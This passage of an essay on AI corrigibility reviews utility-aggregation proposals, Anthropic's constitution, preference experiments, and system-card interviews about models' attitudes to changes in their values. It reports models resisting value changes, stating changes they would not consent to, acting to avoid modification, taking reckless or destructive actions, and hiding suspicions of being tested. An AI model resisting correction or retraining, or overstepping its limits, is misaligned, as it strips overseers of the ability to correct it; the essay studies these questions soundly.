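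Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, suggests using Pettigrew's weighted average instead. A system would try to satisfy both its present goals and its later ones, so it might let people change it. How willing it would be depends on the weights and scores. The agent that expects to save 100 lives with its present goal, or 10 if engineers make it care only about old buildings, might rate its later success with the buildings at 100 on a comparable scale. In that case, if its present goal has weight *w*, keeping the goal scores 100 and changing it scores 10*w* + 100(1 − *w*), or 100 − 90*w*, so the agent still prefers to keep its goal unless *w* is zero.

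It would accept the change if the new goal were easier to satisfy. If the later rating were 130, the change would score 130 − 120*w*, which is more than 100 when *w* is below 0.25. But such an agent would also have a reason to look for easy goals without being asked, which is the problem Aneri's choice of career raised for Pettigrew. A designer using this method has to make the right goals attractive and keep the agent from choosing wrong ones that are even more attractive.

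### Asking a model to value correction

The AI company Anthropic explains the purpose of correction to its Claude models and tries to get them to care about it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants. It asks Claude to value people's ability to understand and correct its dispositions. Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to fix these before they do damage. Askell and colleagues think a good person in Claude's position would accept such correction for now.

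This reasoning appeals to something like a deeper goal of having good values. A model that has this goal, and knows that its training may have failed, has a reason to let others check its values. But the reason weakens as the model becomes more confident. An agent that is 99% sure its values are right will see little to gain from correction and may see a lot to lose. Askell and colleagues therefore ask Claude not to undermine oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, and to put this above its other ethical principles if they conflict.

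Claude's constitution lets it disagree rather than requiring obedience, as long as it doesn't actively undermine people who have the proper authority to check it. The blog post *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics* quotes the constitution's explanation that if Claude always submitted to correction, its good behaviour would depend on Anthropic's own goodness. The reviewer finds it hard to tell whether a model that followed the document would be corrigible enough. Other commentators worry more about giving a model long-term values at all, because it might decide it has to bypass human control for the greater good. They would prefer a model that only follows its current instructions. That model would have less to protect, but it would also be more useful to anyone who gave it harmful instructions.

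Askell and colleagues also expect to revise the document, and say that parts of it may later look "deeply wrong". So a Claude model learns its values partly from a text that includes a warning that those values may be mistaken.

### How willing are present models to change?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models prefer to keep their values. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and worked out from these choices how highly each model ranked each outcome. Larger models were more consistent. When the researchers sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1% of the time.

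The researchers then added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would be reversed in the future. Some reversals were minor, and others swapped something the model ranked very high with something it ranked very low. Models tended to rank a future lower the more severe the reversal was, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models are less inclined to accept big changes to their values, but add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

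Noise may explain part of the trend. Smaller models answered less consistently, and random answers pull a correlation towards zero. Even if every model disliked change equally, the dislike would show up more clearly in the larger ones.

It is also unclear what the models disliked. If a model strongly prefers curing a disease to spreading it, reversing that preference would make the model malicious. Ranking that future low may be like a person's dread of moral decline, and a person who dreads moral decline can still welcome moral improvement. A better test would include severe reversals of preferences with no moral content, and changes that the model itself had described as improvements.

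Developers also ask their models about such changes directly. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on tests of the model, describes about 50 automated interviews on each of 17 aspects of the model's situation. The model was consistently negative about having no say in its training and about possible changes to its values, though it rarely rated anything worse than "mildly negative".

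In three longer interviews, researchers gave the model internal documents about its development and asked what it would not consent to. In at least two of the three, it named these:

- training in faulty environments, which might change its values in ways it doesn't endorse;
- training on text that describes what its reports about itself should contain;
- changes to its values or behaviour that Anthropic doesn't disclose to the people who use it.

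These objections were mainly to how a change might come about, not to change as such. The model was positive about most aspects of its training, and even about its eventual replacement. It also pointed out that people usually develop traits such as emotional security by reflecting on events in their lives, whereas Anthropic instils them in the model directly, which might make them less robust.

The model would give up very little to get its way. Anthropic asked it to choose between one of its own suggested improvements to its situation and some other good outcome. It chose the improvement 83% of the time when the alternative was saving a user several hours of work, but only 12% of the time when the alternative was sparing someone a minor harm, such as an insult. When the question didn't mention the company's welfare team, the 83% fell to 59%. Across five models, protection from manipulation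 and from "feature steering", in which engineers directly adjust a model's internal activity, was among the improvements most often chosen over a small benefit to a user. These choices were hypothetical, like the settlers' peace deals, and the model gave up nothing by making them.

A model's statements about consent are also different from its actions. In some experiments, models have acted to avoid modification. But the misbehaviour that Anthropic (2026) reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5 was different. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and analysis of its internal workings suggested that it recognised them as violations at the time. Such behaviour is dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model was guarding a goal of its own.

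In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by a related model, Fable 5, as "very low". Anthropic has since raised the rating to "low", explaining in its August risk report that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a separate evaluation of goal guarding, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low.

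### Imitation or reasoning?

A language model has learned from many people's views on brainwashing, growing up and staying true to oneself, so it could express a human attitude to changes in its values without having any goals to protect. It might instead object to a change because it has goals and recognizes that the change would interfere with them, and only this kind of objection would support Bostrom's argument.

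The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports several findings that suggest learned imitation. Eleos AI Research, which conducted 259 interviews of its own, found that the model's stated beliefs closely matched the constitution's description of its nature. When Anthropic traced the model's expressions of uncertainty about its experiences, they often led back to training text on that subject. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

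In 83% of the automated interviews, the model itself warned that its reports might be unreliable because they came from its training. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 went further and repeatedly asked researchers to check its reports against evidence of its internal states. This is good advice, though a model could have learned to give it in training.

However, Anthropic did not directly train Mythos Preview to have preferences about most of these aspects of its situation, and its answers were more consistent and harder to sway with leading questions than those of earlier models. Still, a model can pick up an attitude from ordinary human writing without being trained to have it, and its answers can be consistent because it has learned a role well. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and they suspect that shared training text is the cause. The larger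 models also discounted future money in a more human way, steeply at first and then more gradually. People who discount this way often reverse their plans as a reward gets close, which would be odd for an agent that had reasoned its way to a stable goal.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model a goal that no human has. Suppose its goal is to get as many blue tiles as possible into a simulated courtyard, and it expects to manage 100. The researchers offer to change its goal to laying only red tiles. In one version of the offer, other workers will then lay enough blue tiles to bring the total to 105. In another, the total will be only 90. A model that reasons from its goal should accept the first offer and refuse the second. Its choice shouldn't depend on whether the change happens openly or in secret if the number of blue tiles is the same. A model that has learned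 human attitudes may refuse both offers on the grounds that it would no longer be itself, or accept both if the researchers ask politely and explain their reasons.

Even if a model gave the right pattern of answers, some doubt would remain, because models have probably read Bostrom's argument. A model could solve the tile problem as an exam question without ever applying the same reasoning to its own training. Researchers would need to see what it does when nobody has raised the subject, and that is getting harder. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often suspected it was being tested or reasoned about how it would be graded, and didn't always put this into words.

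Imitation can be harmful even without a goal behind it, because a model that has learned to speak like someone resisting brainwashing may also act like that person during retraining. Developers could weaken an imitated attitude by changing what the model learns from, for example by adding stories in which admirable characters ask others to correct them. But if the model objects because it has worked out that retraining would defeat its goal, new stories won't remove that reason. Developers would have to change the goal itself, which is what the model would be trying to prevent.
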